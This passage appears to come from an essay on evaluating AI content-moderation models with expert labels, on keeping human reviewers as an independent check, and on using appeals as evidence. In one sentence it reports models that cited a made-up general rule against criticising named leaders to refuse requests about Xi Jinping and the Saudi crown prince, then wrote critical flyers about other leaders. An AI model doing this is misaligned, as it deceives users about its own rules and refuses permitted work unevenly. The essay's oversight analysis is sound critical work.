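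Random mistakes by experts make a better model's lead look smaller than it is. If experts were wrong at random on 15% of the disputed posts in this example, the model's expected lead would shrink from 2 points to 1.4. A mistaken belief that experts share with reviewers is more dangerous, because blinding doesn't remove it. That is a good reason to include someone who helped write the policy and didn't train the reviewers.

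Hiding the explanations helps because a model's writing style could identify it, and a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is false. In the Oversight Board's tests, some models asked about Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince claimed to have a general rule against criticizing named leaders, then wrote critical flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles III. Experts could read the explanations after recording a verdict, in case one mentions an exception they forgot, as long as the team keeps both their first and final verdicts.

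Blinding can also fail when the experts see no explanations. If they know that the model flags more posts than people do, they may guess that a doubtful flag came from the model. The team can check for this at the end by revealing which posts were in dispute and asking the experts to guess whether the model or a person flagged each one. If their guesses are much better than chance, the blinding didn't work.

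When the team adds a new model, it can reuse the experts' earlier verdicts. It needs new ones only where the model's output differs from a label that no expert has checked. Every model's disagreements with the labels then get the same expert review.

A model may eventually label better than individual experts too. To test this, a team could have other experts settle the disagreements between the model and one expert, without knowing which label came from which. If the other experts sided with the model most of the time, a single expert's first answer would no longer be good enough as a gold label. A label that several experts settled on together might still be, because they would have more time and could correct each other's mistakes.

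Tian and colleagues propose a "Gold-Certified Set", which would make more use of good models. Cheaper labelers would produce a much larger collection of labels, which Pinterest would calibrate against the experts' gold set. This collection could help find rare failures, but it would be less suitable for ranking models that make the same mistakes as the labeler that produced it.

None of these tests can settle a case that the policy leaves open. A policy expert first has to decide what the rule means.

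### What work should people keep?

Supporters of automation want people to spend their time on decisions like these instead of routine labeling. OpenAI argued in 2023 that people could focus on the difficult cases most useful for improving a policy. At Cisco, Berlin and Swanda have people decide what each category should mean and leave individual labels to models. Meta says its experts will write policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the most consequential decisions, including final rulings on appeals over the loss of an account.

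There are good reasons for the change. ECNL (2025), a European group that works on civil society law, says human moderators are vital for understanding context, but that human review is costly, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, four co-chairs of the Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) see potential for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in less widely used languages. They also welcome the chance to spare reviewers some of the worst material.

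Critics think the reviewers do more than supply labels. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the digital rights group EFF, York and McSherry (2026) argue that automation should help human moderators, not replace them. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warns that cuts to safety teams will affect the Global South most, where online abuse has sometimes led to persecution offline.

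One concern is that models may lack local knowledge. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes a Polish post showing a striped curtain in the colors of the transgender flag, with text about "curtains that hang themselves" and "spring cleaning". A reader who knows the flag and the language can see that the post encourages transgender people to kill themselves, but Meta's automated systems missed it.

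That case involved older technology, and a current language model might well understand the post. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can follow local slang and code words. But finding out whether they do requires testing them with people who know the language and the place.

To measure a mistake rate of about 5% to within 2.5 percentage points, such a test needs experts to check roughly 290 decisions. Repeating it in 80 languages would take more than 23,000 checks for a single policy. York and McSherry cite a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology that found that labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili datasets were inconsistent and inaccurate, partly because companies had hired too few annotators who spoke the languages. A company that dismisses its reviewers in a language may no longer be able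 to tell whether its model is failing in that language.

Reviewing is also how some experts learn the job. At Pinterest, the leads who check other people's labels are experienced reviewers. A company can hire a biologist or a lawyer from outside, but not someone who has already seen thousands of its borderline posts. It could replace some of this experience by having trainees label posts that experts have already decided how to label, and then discuss their mistakes. This training would require far fewer people than a full review operation, but the company would have to plan and pay for it.

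A reviewer who is less accurate than a model can also be a better check on it than a second good model, if the reviewer shares fewer of its mistakes. Suppose a model mislabels 40 of 1,000 posts. A reviewer mislabels 100, including ten of those 40, so comparing their labels exposes 30 of the model's mistakes. A second model also mislabels 40, but 30 of them are posts the first model got wrong, so comparing the two models exposes only ten of the first model's mistakes.

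Using the reviewer takes more expert time than using the second model. The reviewer and the model disagree on 120 posts, and experts have to check them all to find the 30 mistakes. With the second model, they would check 20 posts and find ten mistakes. That may be enough for a low-risk policy. For threats of violence, finding 20 more mistakes is probably worth another 100 checks.

This is a reason to keep some independent human labeling even where models are more accurate, but not to have people label everything. A company could move most reviewers off routine decisions and still have a group in each major language label a random sample of posts without seeing the model's answers. Deciding how many people to keep is harder. Meta's employees say that some of its teams are already too small, and the company's average error rates can't show whether that is true.

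### Appeals as outside evidence

A user who appeals may know things that neither the model nor the expert does. They can explain that a post was satire, or that it quoted a threat in order to condemn it. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, on a 2026 case about a banned Instagram account, calls on platforms to let users give written reasons for an appeal, prioritize human review in edge cases, and tell users what part automation played.

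Appeals can reveal a mistake that affects many people. In a 2022 case, Meta had wrongly added a cartoon to a bank of prohibited images, and its software removed every copy it recognized. According to Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board*, 215 users appealed and 98% won. Each successful appeal reversed one removal, but Meta didn't correct the label itself and left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case.

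The share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the error rate, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Suppose a model removes 10,000 posts and is wrong about 500 of them. If users appeal 20% of the wrong removals and 4% of the correct ones, there are 480 appeals, of which 100 should succeed. The success rate is 21%, although only 5% of the removals were mistakes.

The number of successful appeals can also make a model look better than it is. If users in another country were only a tenth as likely to appeal, the same number of mistakes would produce ten successful appeals instead of 100, and the model would seem to work far better there. A member of the Oversight Board writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that people who lose their accounts are often unable to appeal, or find the process opaque and impractical.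 Appeals against removals also contain no information about violations that the model missed.

It also matters who decides the appeal. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports that many of the more than 750 public comments on the Instagram case came from users who suspected that no person had been involved even in the appeal. Users can't usually verify this, and Meta says that people make the final decision in such appeals. But if the model that removed a post also decided the appeal, it could repeat its mistake, and the failed appeal would seem to confirm that the removal was correct. York and McSherry recommend that human moderators decide all appeals.

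A company can avoid some of these problems by treating successful appeals as leads. When several appeals concern similar posts, experts can search for more posts like them, including ones whose authors never appealed. The company still needs a random sample to estimate how often the model is wrong. According to a case summary from CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, the Oversight Board has urged Meta to keep auditing a representative sample of its automated removals so that it can reverse mistakes and learn from them.

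The Board has also begun to address language models directly. Aswad and colleagues ask Meta to regularly audit how its models actually perform, and to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. In its 2024 paper, the Board had already warned companies not to judge a model by tests in English, or by averages that give English too much weight. On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced new research to guide the industry.

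If Meta publishes such results, outsiders will need to know which appeals it used for training. A model that has learned from past appeal decisions should do well on those cases, so its results on them can't show that it is ready to replace the people who decided them. Newer appeals that Meta has kept out of training would be a fairer test, especially if the experts who judge them don't know what the model decided.
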